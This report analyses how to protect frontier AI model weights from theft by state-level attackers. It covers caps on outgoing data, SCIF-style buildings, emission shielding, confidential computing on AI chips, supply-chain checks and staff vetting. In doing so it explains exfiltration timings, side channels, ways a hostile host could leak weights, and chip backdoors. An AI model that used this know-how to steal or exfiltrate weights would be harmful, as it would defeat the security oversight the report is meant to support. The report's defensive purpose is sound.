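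Internal research needs much less. Rinberg estimated that about 20 colleagues in AI safety and their coding agents together received around 0.7 gigabytes a day from models. At that rate a thousand researchers would need about 35 gigabytes a day. Under a cap at that level, copying out a one-terabyte model would take four weeks, and a five-terabyte model nearly five months. The same colleagues sent the models about 20 times as much data as they got back, but that is incoming traffic and doesn't count towards the cap.

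Automated research could shrink this advantage, because thousands of AI agents can process far more text than a thousand people can read. Pictures and video would shrink it further, since one image can take up as much space as several hundred pages of text.

A public product also tends to run in many data centres, each with its own copy of the weights, so a strict cap at one does not protect the copies at the others. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises Anthropic's August report as saying that protecting weights gets harder as the company adds computing power from providers whose security is uneven.

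Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, propose compressing text before it leaves and restoring it for the customer on a computer outside the boundary. Ordinary language compresses well because it is predictable, while weights generally do not, so compression shrinks the legitimate traffic and allows a tighter cap. Rinberg's figures suggest about a tenfold gain for typical chatbot conversations, so a theft that would have taken one day would take ten. This is a real improvement, but a patient intelligence service could still wait ten days.

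They also sketch a more extreme design in which the most capable model sends out only yes-or-no answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply under a looser cap. They note that this might not help if the weaker model were also dangerous enough to need a severe cap.

### Secrets too small to protect

A cap does almost nothing to stop the theft of small files. At 1 megabit per second, a 100-kilobyte document describing a new training method leaves in less than a second, and 50 megabytes of source code leaves in about seven minutes. Passwords and encryption keys are even smaller. A cap low enough to hold back a single page of text would also hold back the model's answers, so nobody could use the model.

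Other measures, such as the outer air gap in the SL5 draft, have to protect these secrets. Anthropic said in 2025 that its ASL-3 standard focused on weights, and that its wider security programme covered its other intellectual property.

Caps on outgoing data also protect smaller models less. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the American research non-profit MIRI, puts the weights of a leading model at hundreds of gigabytes or more. At 1 megabit per second, a 300-gigabyte model would leave in 28 days, compared with 93 days for the one-terabyte example. Some companies also adapt an openly published model with a small private set of extra weights, which Rinberg puts at 10 to 200 megabytes. Under a cap of 0.7 gigabytes a day, these extra weights could leave in 20 minutes to seven hours. If developers learn to fit dangerous abilities into smaller models, they will have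 to tighten their caps to get the same delay.

Nor does a cap stop an intruder from using the model where it is, or from sabotaging it.

### Moving weights on drives

Companies sometimes have a good reason to move a whole model, such as running it at a second site. The SL5 draft requires encrypted drives for this, and for any other transfer too large for the enclave's cap.

A courier who delivers a one-terabyte drive in 24 hours moves data at an average of about 93 megabits per second, much faster than the capped connection, and a second drive doubles that. The cap doesn't limit data carried this way, so protection depends on the encryption and the people involved. A lost drive should be useless to whoever finds it if the company keeps the key elsewhere. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" without listing them. It also calls for companies to focus their dual-authorisation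 rules, which require two people to approve an action, on operations involving protected models or their keys.

Thiergart and colleagues speculate that drives might make some training across several sites possible. Each site would train its own copy of the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, and couriers would carry the corrections to the model between sites once a day. Researchers would first have to show that the model still learned well with such rare exchanges. The company would also have drives containing a full set of corrections in transit every day.

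## Data-centre buildings and physical access

The building has to protect against attacks that a cap on outgoing data cannot stop. Someone could walk out of a data centre with a drive in their pocket, hide a recording device in the server hall, or sit outside with an aerial and pick up the faint signals that computers give off.

The SL5 draft takes most of its building rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are spaces for highly classified material. A SCIF can be as small as a shipping container or as large as a whole building. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the practical instructions, down to the spacing of the screws.

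Thiergart and colleagues adapt these rules mainly by swapping terms. Protected models and secrets replace classified information, and the company's own vetting replaces government clearance. The company's chief security officer or site security manager replaces the official who approves a finished SCIF for use. That makes approval much less independent, because the person giving it now answers to the company that wants its data centre open.

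A company would follow only the parts of ICD 705 that address the threats it is worried about. Guarding only against the theft of weights and encryption keys requires fewer measures than also guarding against sabotage, misbehaving models and the theft of research ideas. For example, soundproofing does almost nothing to protect weights, but it keeps an eavesdropper from overhearing a training method. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may eventually need a version of ICD 705 written for AI data centres.

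### From the fence to the server hall

The outermost layers are fences, guarded entrances and controlled areas around the protected rooms. They are meant to make it more likely that someone notices an intruder before he reaches anything important. The draft asks companies to consider these layers when they choose a site and lay out the buildings, since a wide strip of empty land is hard to add later.

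The draft divides the space inside buildings into Red Zones and Black Zones. Every computer with network access to protected information has to be in a Red Zone. That includes researchers' workstations as well as servers, so an office in San Francisco with a terminal on the protected network must meet the same building rules as the data centre. A Black Zone has no network path to protected information. It can be in the same building as a Red Zone, and might hold the reception desk, the canteen and ordinary offices with internet access.

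The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier, with no gaps even where pipes, ducts and power cables pass through. SCIF walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling, whereas ordinary office partitions often stop at a suspended ceiling and leave a space above it that sound or a person can get through.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's standard wall is made of ordinary materials, with three layers of plasterboard on studs, sound-absorbing filling and sealed edges. The Center adds steel mesh or plywood for rooms that have no outer layers of security and where people leave secret material out. It lists eight inches of reinforced concrete only as one way to build a vault. Breaking through walls like these is slow and noisy and leaves visible damage, but catching the intruder depends on alarms and guards.

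Windows let out light, sound and radio signals, so Red Zones have none. If a safety code requires one, it must be shielded and must not open. The lack of windows doesn't matter in a server hall, which doesn't need daylight, but it will be unpopular in an office full of researchers. The wireless ban covers equipment as well as phones, so keyboards and headsets need cables.

Every way in or out of a Red Zone has a vestibule, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once. After a person enters and the first door closes, the system checks their identity in at least two ways before it opens the second. Sensors detect whether anyone else has entered with them. This defeats tailgating, where an intruder follows an employee through a door, and makes a borrowed badge much less useful. Only people with the highest level of vetting may go in unescorted. A data centre receives very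 large numbers of server racks, so at least one vestibule would have to be big enough for freight.

### Five minutes or fifteen

Sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors cover the interior. Guards must arrive within five minutes of an alarm if protected material is accessible outside locked containers, which ICD 705 calls open storage. They have 15 minutes under closed storage, where staff lock the material in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty.

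A server hall would presumably count as open storage, because nobody can lock a running server in a safe. A room where the company keeps spare encrypted drives in approved safes could qualify for the longer response-time limit. The official specification is also more flexible than the draft's summary suggests, because it lets an accrediting official extend the response time to 15 minutes at a site with good outer layers of security.

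Five minutes is still long enough to pull a drive out of a server. The guards are more likely to catch a thief on his way out than at the rack, which is another reason to have a fence. They would also have to be based on the site, because few police forces could promise to reach a rural area in five minutes. *Data Center Warfare*, an article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, reports that 67 per cent of planned new American data centres are in rural areas.

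### Signals through the wall

The changing electric currents inside a working computer produce weak radio signals, and its cables act as aerials. The computer's power use also varies as it works, so someone who measures the supply line outside the building can learn something about the calculation. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the American think tank IAPS, explains that attackers can use such measurements to infer secrets, including encryption keys.

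Leaking signals put encryption keys at greater risk than weights because keys are much smaller, typically 256 bits. If a signal leaked 1,000 bits a second, a listener would have the key in about a quarter of a second but would need about 250 years to get a one-terabyte model. Real signals are much harder to interpret. Even so, a tiny leak matters because someone who has stolen an encrypted drive can use the key to decrypt the model on it.

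TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work on these signals and the rules for containing them. The draft calls for two main countermeasures, shielding and power conditioning. Shielding is a layer of metal in the walls, floor and ceiling that reflects or absorbs radio waves. One of the official wall designs uses a sheet of foil between the plywood and the plasterboard. The metal has to be continuous, because a badly fitted door or an unfiltered wire can let the signal out. Power conditioning uses dedicated equipment between the machines and the outside supply to even out or filter electrical fluctuations, so that the supply line reveals much less about the work inside.

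Shielded cabinets around the racks add another layer of protection for the machines that hold weights. Distance also helps, because radio signals weaken as they spread. Under the official specification, whether a SCIF needs radio shielding depends partly on how strong its signals are at the edge of the area its owner can inspect. A company with a few hundred metres of its own land on every side therefore has an advantage over a tenant who shares a wall with other occupants.

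Heat makes an AI data centre harder to shield. The Modern War Institute says that a rack of AI chips can require more than 100 kilowatts, compared with five to 15 for a conventional rack. Nearly all of that power turns into heat. Removing it takes far more pipes and ducts than an office SCIF has, and each one needs an opening in the shield that could leak signals.

It is hard to say how much shielding would be enough. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such measurements, and notes that independent researchers struggle to study it because the designs are secret. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used data-centre standards and found that they rarely recommend sufficient controls on these signals outside classified settings.

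### Cables between buildings

A cable that leaves a Red Zone is easier to reach than anything inside it. The draft therefore requires a protected distribution system for all traffic from a weight enclave that crosses the Red Zone's perimeter. This can be a hardened pipe around the cable or a carrier with an alarm that goes off if someone disturbs it. The rule applies even to encrypted traffic, because an attacker who can't read the data could still record it for later or cut the cable.

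In their summary of the design, Thiergart and colleagues describe these systems as intended for nearby connections. That is the practical reading, since a company can bury an alarmed pipe between two buildings on its own campus but not between Texas and California, so over long distances it has to depend on the paired encryption devices.

### Before the builders arrive

The plans have to include the shape of the site, the metal in the walls, the openings for pipes, the power conditioning and the buried cable routes from the start, or the company will have to tear out finished work. Guards, locks and cameras can be added late in the project. The draft calls for TEMPEST measures to be built in during construction as far as practicable, and the official specification is similar on this point. A solid existing wall can sometimes count towards the standard, so some older buildings may be suitable.

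Some of the protection comes from controlling how the facility is built. Under the official rules, a site security manager writes a construction security plan, which the accrediting official must approve before the building contract is awarded. The plan covers who may enter the site, what the guards search and who may see the drawings. The specification gives preference to American companies with American workers. These measures are meant to stop someone from hiding a device in a wall before the room holds any secrets. Although a company can replace a wall years later, it can't supervise the original construction retroactively.

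The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims to have built containers or modular units to SCIF standards may be inaccurate, so a lab that buys a ready-made secure room may not get one that meets those standards.

Government approval is also slow. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, gives a timeline of 12 to 18 months, possibly longer. The SL5 Task Force allows only six months for a switch to SL5, so a company that wanted government approval would have to apply well before deciding to switch. Letting the company's own security officer approve the building avoids this wait but removes the independent check.

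Anyone designing a building now also has to guess which rules will apply when it opens. Stolley and colleagues described a 2025 overhaul of ICD 705 that demanded much heavier radio shielding, and expected many, if not most, existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild. In May 2026, a government memo withdrew the compliance planning that contractors had been working from. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield reports that the older version 1.5.1 remains in force, but expects stricter requirements eventually. A company building from scratch would be wise to install the heavier shielding anyway.

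### Somebody else's building

AI companies often run their models in buildings that belong to someone else. In a colocation centre, several companies rent space for their servers in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that American and Chinese companies sometimes rent in the same building. A spy could then enter as a legitimate customer and pass through the outer layers of security without triggering the early warning they are meant to give.

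A tenant can build a Red Zone inside a rented building, but needs the landlord's cooperation. If the outer layers belong to the landlord, ICD 705 requires a formal agreement about them. According to Stolley and colleagues, the tenant may also need permission to alter the walls, and has to move out during the work. They add that retrofitting may cost more than rebuilding, and that the two sides have to settle who pays, who maintains the room, who is liable for a breach and whether the tenant must restore the space when the lease ends. For a company with thousands of AI chips in the room, moving out could be the largest expense.

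When an AI company rents computing power rather than floor space, the provider usually runs the building too. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, states that CoreWeave is responsible for the physical security of its data centres in the United States and Europe, as well as for the chips, storage and network. This division is sensible for most customers, but it means that a company that has promised to protect dangerous weights relies on another firm to control the fences, doors and guards. There seems to be little public information about what the leading AI companies require of their providers by contract.

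*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers. This is right about access to the building but less clear for the data, since someone in the same room as a server can't necessarily read what is on it. Some cloud providers design their servers so that no employee has a master login. But a determined attacker with unlimited time beside a machine can attack the hardware, so the claim that the provider can't read the weights depends on how well the chips resist physical attack.

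### The bill

Published figures on cost are scarce. *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, an article in the trade magazine *Area Development*, gives an average cost of $350 to $1,000 per square foot for SCIFs. At the upper figure, a million square feet would cost $1 billion. By comparison, the Modern War Institute mentions a single planned data-centre site in Michigan at $16 billion.

The average covers SCIFs in general, including offices and workshops, so it may badly underestimate the cost of a shielded hall full of 100-kilowatt racks. It also excludes guards' wages. Even if the true figure were several times higher, money would probably not be the main obstacle for the richest AI companies. They are trying to open data centres as fast as they can get power, so an extra year of construction and approval could hurt them more than the expense of building securely.

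### Data centres abroad

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. An attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai followed about a month later, and Iran declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets. SCIF walls would not have helped, because they are designed to stop break-ins and eavesdropping.

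Brookings, an American think tank, sees physical attack as one of four risks for AI data centres overseas. Spies or insiders could steal weights, sabotage the site or gain hidden access to it. The host government could use its own laws to demand data or changes in how the site operates, and even a close ally's laws may not match American interests. Over time, the host could also gain leverage over the United States, because moving a data centre is expensive. Better walls and guards help prevent theft and sabotage, but they don't protect against the host's legal demands.

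Reinforced buildings, underground halls, drone jamming and air defences can reduce the danger of attack. Brookings warns that they are costly and may still fail against a long campaign of cheap drones, or against strikes on the power supply. No agreement with a host country can guarantee a data centre's safety.

It is unclear who would guard these sites. Brookings names no guard force, but it warns that if too many training sites are built abroad, the United States could end up with new commitments to defend them. The Modern War Institute's article likewise advises military commanders to consider how to defend data centres in a conflict. The host country's forces are the obvious choice for air defence, but a company worried about the host spying on it would not want them inside the fence.

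ICD 705 requires SCIFs abroad to have outer layers of security. A SCIF can meet this rule by being inside a military, embassy, government or contractor compound with a dedicated response force of "U.S. persons" (citizens and certain legal residents). A fenced compound with controlled gates is also enough on its own, so the rule does not strictly require American guards. A commercial data centre that wanted them would need the host country's permission, and probably its agreement on whether they could carry weapons.

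Building abroad is also slower. The Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* describes projects where cleared American guards often control access to the building site, and American technicians with top-secret clearance monitor the work. Everything going into the SCIF, from bags of screws to air-handling units, has to wait in secure storage after inspection or approval. Embassies can accept these precautions for a few rooms, but an AI data centre would need them for enormous quantities of cooling equipment, cable and steel, in an industry where companies compete on how fast they can build.

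Companies still have reasons to build data centres abroad. IAPS expects limits on energy and permits to push many AI data centres outside the West, where it thinks they will be especially vulnerable. OpenAI runs a programme, OpenAI for Countries, to build data centres with foreign governments. Before the Iranian strikes, CNAS (2025), another American think tank, recommended that the United States keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards.

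American policy is now hard to predict. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the same two countries for large AI data centres. On 20 November 2026 he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, Associated Press). He did not say how he would enforce it, and said he had not yet told his officials.

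Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's charitable arm, prefers deciding case by case which work can go to which country. This has a technical basis, because answering customers' questions works better from a data centre near them, whereas training can happen almost anywhere. A company could therefore train its most dangerous models at home and run only weaker ones in the Gulf. It would have to keep to that arrangement even when only the overseas site had spare power.

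## Protecting weights inside AI chips

Encryption protects a model's weights on a drive or a cable, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to use them. While a model runs, a complete readable copy of its weights is in the memory of the machines running it. A hacker who controls those machines, or a cloud provider's technician with physical access to them, may be able to copy the weights. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data unreadable to a machine's operator even while the processor is using it.

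An AI server has two kinds of processor. The AI chips, also called accelerators, do the model's arithmetic. Most are GPUs, and NVIDIA is the largest maker. The host processor runs the operating system, loads data and sends work to the AI chips. It can normally read their memory, so anyone who takes over the host can read the weights. The SL5 draft requires AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker fully controls the host.

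### From the drive to the chip and back

Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to be readable only inside the AI chip. Their requirements add up to this sequence:

1. The chip starts up and checks its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It refuses any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed.
2. The chip sends the company a signed report of its identity and the firmware it is running. This is attestation.
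3. If the report is in order, the company sends the encrypted weights.
4. The chip blocks the host from the part of its memory that will hold the weights, and only then decrypts them.
5. The chip runs approved, signed programs on the weights, and encrypts whatever it sends to other AI chips.
6. The chip encrypts the results before it lets the host read them.

Attestation depends on a root of trust, the part of a chip that every other check relies on. It usually includes a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the silicon. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, this key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host in the company's current Blackwell chips. A counterfeit chip, or a program imitating a chip, lacks this key, so it can't sign a valid attestation report. The report also contains measurements, numbers calculated from the exact contents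 of the firmware. If someone alters the firmware, its measurement no longer matches the approved one.

A valid report shows that a genuine chip is running the expected firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. The company also has to trust the manufacturer, which writes and signs that firmware. Confidential computing therefore lets a company trust its cloud provider less, but makes it depend more on the chip manufacturer.

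Memory isolation stops the host from reading protected memory on the chip. Hardware on the chip checks each outside read request and rejects any that involve that memory. Some systems let the host set the rules for these checks, but the draft requires the chip to set them, so that even an administrator with full privileges on the host can't change them.

Large models also need encrypted links between chips. NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least four. Data passes between them constantly as the model runs. The draft requires the chips to encrypt this traffic in hardware and check one another's identity directly, without relying on the host.

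The weights are still readable in the chip's own memory and computing circuits. Someone who opens or probes the chip might extract them there, so the draft requires tamper protection for those parts as well as for the key. For example, a chip might erase its data when it detects an intrusion.

### What today's chips can do

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs do part of this. Thiergart and colleagues say that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected mode in the host processor. NVIDIA's own documentation, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), confirms that confidential computing on these chips requires an Intel or AMD host with such a mode. The host sets aside a confidential virtual machine that the rest of the server can't read, and the GPU works as an extension of it.

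After attestation, the company can send this virtual machine the keys that decrypt the model. The keys are then on the host side, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's protected mode could expose them even if the GPU worked perfectly. Researchers have found ways to undermine such modes.

The draft's claim that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks is slightly too harsh. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" among the threats NVIDIA defends against, such as a device inserted in the wiring between components to record traffic, but they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". That exclusion is reasonable for most customers but wrong for SL5, where the attacker may be an intelligence service with a laboratory and a stolen chip.

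Some gaps have closed quickly. Hopper's protected mode for eight GPUs left the links between them unencrypted, which NVIDIA says it did to improve performance. Hopper's successor, Blackwell, encrypts those links.

Confidential computing now slows AI chips only slightly. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter model on Blackwell Ultra chips with the protection on and off. Turning it on reduced output per GPU by 1 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the number and length of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", which is near the better end of that range. Even a 7.5 per cent loss is small compared with the other drawbacks of SL5, such as keeping the best model off the market.

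The next generation, Vera Rubin, was in production by June 2026, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. NVIDIA describes a rack of 72 GPUs and their host processors as a single protected system, with encryption on every path between them. NVIDIA usually checks attestation reports through an online service, which a machine on an air-gapped network couldn't reach, but Vera Rubin also supports attestation without that service.

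| What the SL5 draft requires | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in identity and attestation | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypted links between AI chips | Yes, for up to eight GPUs | Yes, across a rack of 72 GPUs |
| Memory isolation that doesn't rely on the host | No | No, the host is part of the protected system |
| Protection against sophisticated physical attack | No, NVIDIA excludes it | Not among the protections NVIDIA lists |
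| Checks against leaks through a series of approved operations | No | Not among the protections NVIDIA lists |

NVIDIA now also makes the host processor, so customers no longer have to trust Intel or AMD. But they still have to trust the host processor, and a flaw in it could expose the weights.

Google has also kept to conventional host processors. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the 8tx, a version of Google's own AI chip announced in November 2026, uses AMD hosts. This is probably because Google's audited security software runs only on the type of processor that AMD and Intel make.

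On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run protected models on dedicated servers owned by cloud providers and other companies, according to Sina's *Nvidia expands confidential computing services* (2026, in Chinese). The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that would tie weights to approved hardware. The standard is at an early stage, and Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

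Outsiders have trouble judging how well these protections work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 academic study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to piece together how it worked before they could test whether data stayed protected between host and GPU. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA. A company planning for SL5 would want far more research like this, preferably with the manufacturer's help.

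### Taking the host out of the trusted part

Thiergart and colleagues name two promising lines of research. The first is Ascend-CC, a design by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) at Huawei and ETH Zurich. They trust only the AI chip and assume that an attacker controls everything else in the server.

Encryption alone can't protect the weights, because the host still controls which tasks the chip runs. Running a model involves many small tasks, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or copying a result to another part of memory. Each may be harmless by itself, but a hostile host could add or rearrange tasks so that some of the weights end up in the output.

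Ascend-CC therefore checks the task list. Before handing over the model, its owner encrypts the weights and programs and calculates a cryptographic code from the programs in their proper order. When the host sends the start command, the chip first cuts off the host's access to the memory and the task list. It then checks the tasks and programs against codes from the model's owner and the user. If anything differs, the chip stops; otherwise, it decrypts the weights. The chip also refuses debugging commands, which engineers normally use to look at its memory.

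Dhar and colleagues built this on an existing Huawei chip by changing its firmware, without adding hardware. The design slowed a model with 125 million parameters by 0.91 per cent and one with eight billion by 0.028 per cent. It should also suit GPUs and other accelerators that work through a list of tasks, which matters because an American AI company is unlikely to buy Huawei chips.

These results are good, but on a small scale. The chip had 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 70-billion-parameter model, let alone one with a trillion parameters spread over many chips. The design also doesn't cover side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or power use. It solves much of the problem of a hostile host, but doesn't address physical attacks, which SL5 also requires protection against.

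Removing the host from the trusted part would also make it harder for the GPUs to use the host's memory. In Vera Rubin, they can use up to 1.5 terabytes per host processor almost as if it were their own. If the host were not trusted, the GPUs would have to give up that memory or encrypt everything they stored there. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to include the host in the protected system, and most of its customers don't expect an attack by a state.

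### Allowing only verified operations

The other approach restricts what a chip can run. A program for an AI chip is called a kernel, and the host normally starts many kernels one after another. Engineers can fuse several into one larger kernel whose steps always run in the same order. The company would verify that each fused kernel can't leak the weights, alone or in combination with the others, and the chips would run only these verified kernels.

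Fusing kernels helps because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of kernels. With 100 approved kernels, there are 10,000 ways to run two in a row and a million ways to run three, compared with 100 and 1,000 for ten larger kernels. Fusing also leaves a hostile host fewer kernels to rearrange.

An AI company could do this without waiting for a chip maker to redesign its chips, but it would have to write and verify the kernels itself. The method seems best suited to running a finished model, which repeats much the same calculation for every word. Interpretability researchers would have to wait for each new kernel to be verified. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either approach is feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability work, or even for ordinary use.

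### A sealed module for the weights

In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for AI security. OpenAI called for trusted AI chips in 2024, and Anthropic has co-written a paper on running models with confidential computing. Yet it did not make the experts' top ten for cost-effectiveness, which accounts for how hard the work is and how much is already under way.

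Some of the difficulty is operational. Attestation has no common format, so a company with several kinds of chip needs a different system for each. Most current work protects finished models, although training handles equally sensitive material. Security staff also need a way to investigate incidents inside an environment built to keep them out.

The agenda also expresses doubt that confidential computing on ordinary chips can withstand attacks by the most capable states. Even the best versions rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights. The agenda therefore proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations with them. The secure weight module ranked eighth in importance and also missed the cost-effectiveness list.

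The module would have no operating system or general-purpose commands. It would accept a question, run the model and return an answer. The company could write the weights into a dedicated store once, and fixed circuits would let the module calculate with them but never send them out. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations. Banks already keep encryption keys in sealed devices that work on this principle, but those devices do much simpler calculations. The agenda's suggested target is a slowdown of less than 10 per cent.

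The best argument for building a device this simple is that it would be easier to verify than a GPU. But the main design only runs finished models, so the weights would need other protection during training. It also would not prevent distillation.

### Checking the hardware before it arrives

All of these protections depend on the chip matching its maker's design. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Attestation might not reveal the backdoor, because the altered chip could have a genuine key and run genuine firmware.

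The draft's supply-chain rules mostly follow existing NIST guidance. A company records who its suppliers are, what each one provides and how much damage a compromised part could do. It buys from bidders and manufacturers on approved lists. It uses its contracts to extend the security requirements to subcontractors, and it looks into their suppliers too. It also vets outside engineers who have access to critical designs.

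When hardware arrives, the company checks it for counterfeits and signs of tampering. Inspectors can X-ray critical components, analyse their materials and run electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. Engineers also test a sample of the AI chips to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, attestation works and the chips reject unsigned firmware.

Testing a sample is a good way to find a fault that affects every chip, but a poor way to find one altered chip in a large delivery. A company that buys 10,000 chips and tests 100 at random has a 1 per cent chance of picking the altered one. Even then, the test might miss the alteration, since a Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors and a deliberate change could involve very few of them. Control over the factory and the delivery route therefore matters more than inspection at the end.

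The draft recommends using several suppliers where possible. This protects a company against shortages, but it doesn't help secrecy the way the paired encryption devices between sites do. If a company runs the same model on chips from two makers, an attacker needs a flaw in only one maker's chips.

American defence agencies have a Trusted Foundry programme that vets chip makers for sensitive work, but private companies can use it only when working for the government. The draft suggests using the programme for some components if the government agrees to help.

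### Asking years in advance

Nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip, so security features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the chip maker sends the final plans to the factory. The draft therefore tells AI companies to approach chip makers while the architecture can still change and to require the features in purchase contracts.

That makes the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 tight. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop. Counted from the end of 2026, that is mid-2028 to the end of 2030. The complete secure weight module is probably several years from production. A company would then have to get the chips manufactured, delivered, inspected and installed in large numbers.

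Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time. If none are ready, an SL5 data centre would have to rely more on its walls, isolated network and staff.

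## Staff access, vetting and two-person approval

However well a company isolates its network and protects its chips, some staff still have to work with the weights. Employees approve the programs that enter a weight enclave, control the encryption keys and replace broken servers. An air gap does not stop these people because they work inside it, and encryption does not stop an employee whose job includes using the key.

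Staff have to install the cap on outgoing data and carry the encrypted drives that the cap doesn't cover. The company has to decide whom to trust with these jobs and assess how much harm one person could do alone. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes the most sophisticated insiders, while the SL5 draft is meant to cover them.

### Five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues propose giving every position in the company a sensitivity level that describes how much access the job carries, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate jobs to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. RAND's similarly named security levels, such as SL5, describe how well a system resists attack.

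| Level | Background check | Monitoring | Main obligations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form, new check every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Closer | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
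| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Closer still | Acknowledging the dual-authorisation rules, giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, new check every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. Repeat checks come only five months sooner at the top level than at the bottom, so most of the extra protection comes from the interviews and monitoring. A move to a more sensitive job or a warning sign also triggers a new check.

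Monitoring works better if departments share what they know. Human resources may know about an employee's grievance, for example, while the security team has noticed the same person making odd requests for files. The draft therefore calls for an insider threat programme that brings these departments together with the company's lawyers and can suspend someone's access.

An AI company also needs to monitor what its models produce. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on export controls and staff vetting, points out that most industries log who opened which file, but an internal model can generate sensitive information on demand. It recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs.

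### No one alone in the room

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone, the hardened area around the protected network, without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The escorts and the two-person rule are needed because the identity checks in the entrance vestibules don't show what people do inside.

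Keeping two people on site around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, which requires at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. Escorts for repair crews would require more staff.

Researchers' workstations must also be in Red Zones. Read literally, the draft would therefore require a company either to clear most of its researchers to SenL-5, the top level, which is meant for weight custodians, or to have custodians escort them all day. Neither seems workable for a large lab. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, an undated working version of the vetting rule, refers instead to people with unescorted access to weight enclaves. If the Task Force narrows the entry rule in the same way, far fewer people would need SenL-5 clearance.

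### A request to use the weights

Dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain commands, and each company chooses which ones. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a SenL-5 custodian.

For example, an engineer who wants to fine-tune a protected model overnight submits a request naming the model, the program, the machines and the hours. A custodian checks that the program is approved, that the machines are inside the enclave and that the job fits the engineer's project. Once both have approved, the system releases the decryption key to the chips for that run, without showing it to either of them. The permission expires in the morning, and a log records who approved what. The draft requires the two approvals and some technical means of enforcing them, and the other details in this example are one sensible way to arrange it.

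One means of enforcement is approval software that refuses to act until it has both approvals. Another is to split the key. The company picks a random number R as long as the key K. One custodian gets R, and the other gets K ⊕ R, which has a 1 wherever the bits of K and R differ and a 0 wherever they match. Either share alone looks random and reveals nothing about the key, but combining them in the same way gives K back:

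(K ⊕ R) ⊕ R = K

A sealed device can combine the two shares so that neither custodian ever holds the whole key. But if either share is lost, the key is lost too. A company might therefore prefer a scheme in which any two of five custodians can rebuild the key.

Standing access, which lasts until someone removes it, is more convenient than temporary permission because staff don't have to wait for a custodian. But if an engineer needs the weights for four hours a week, standing access leaves them open to her account for all 168 hours, 42 times as long as she needs. A hacker who stole her password could use that access immediately, whereas under dual authorisation he would still have to persuade a custodian.

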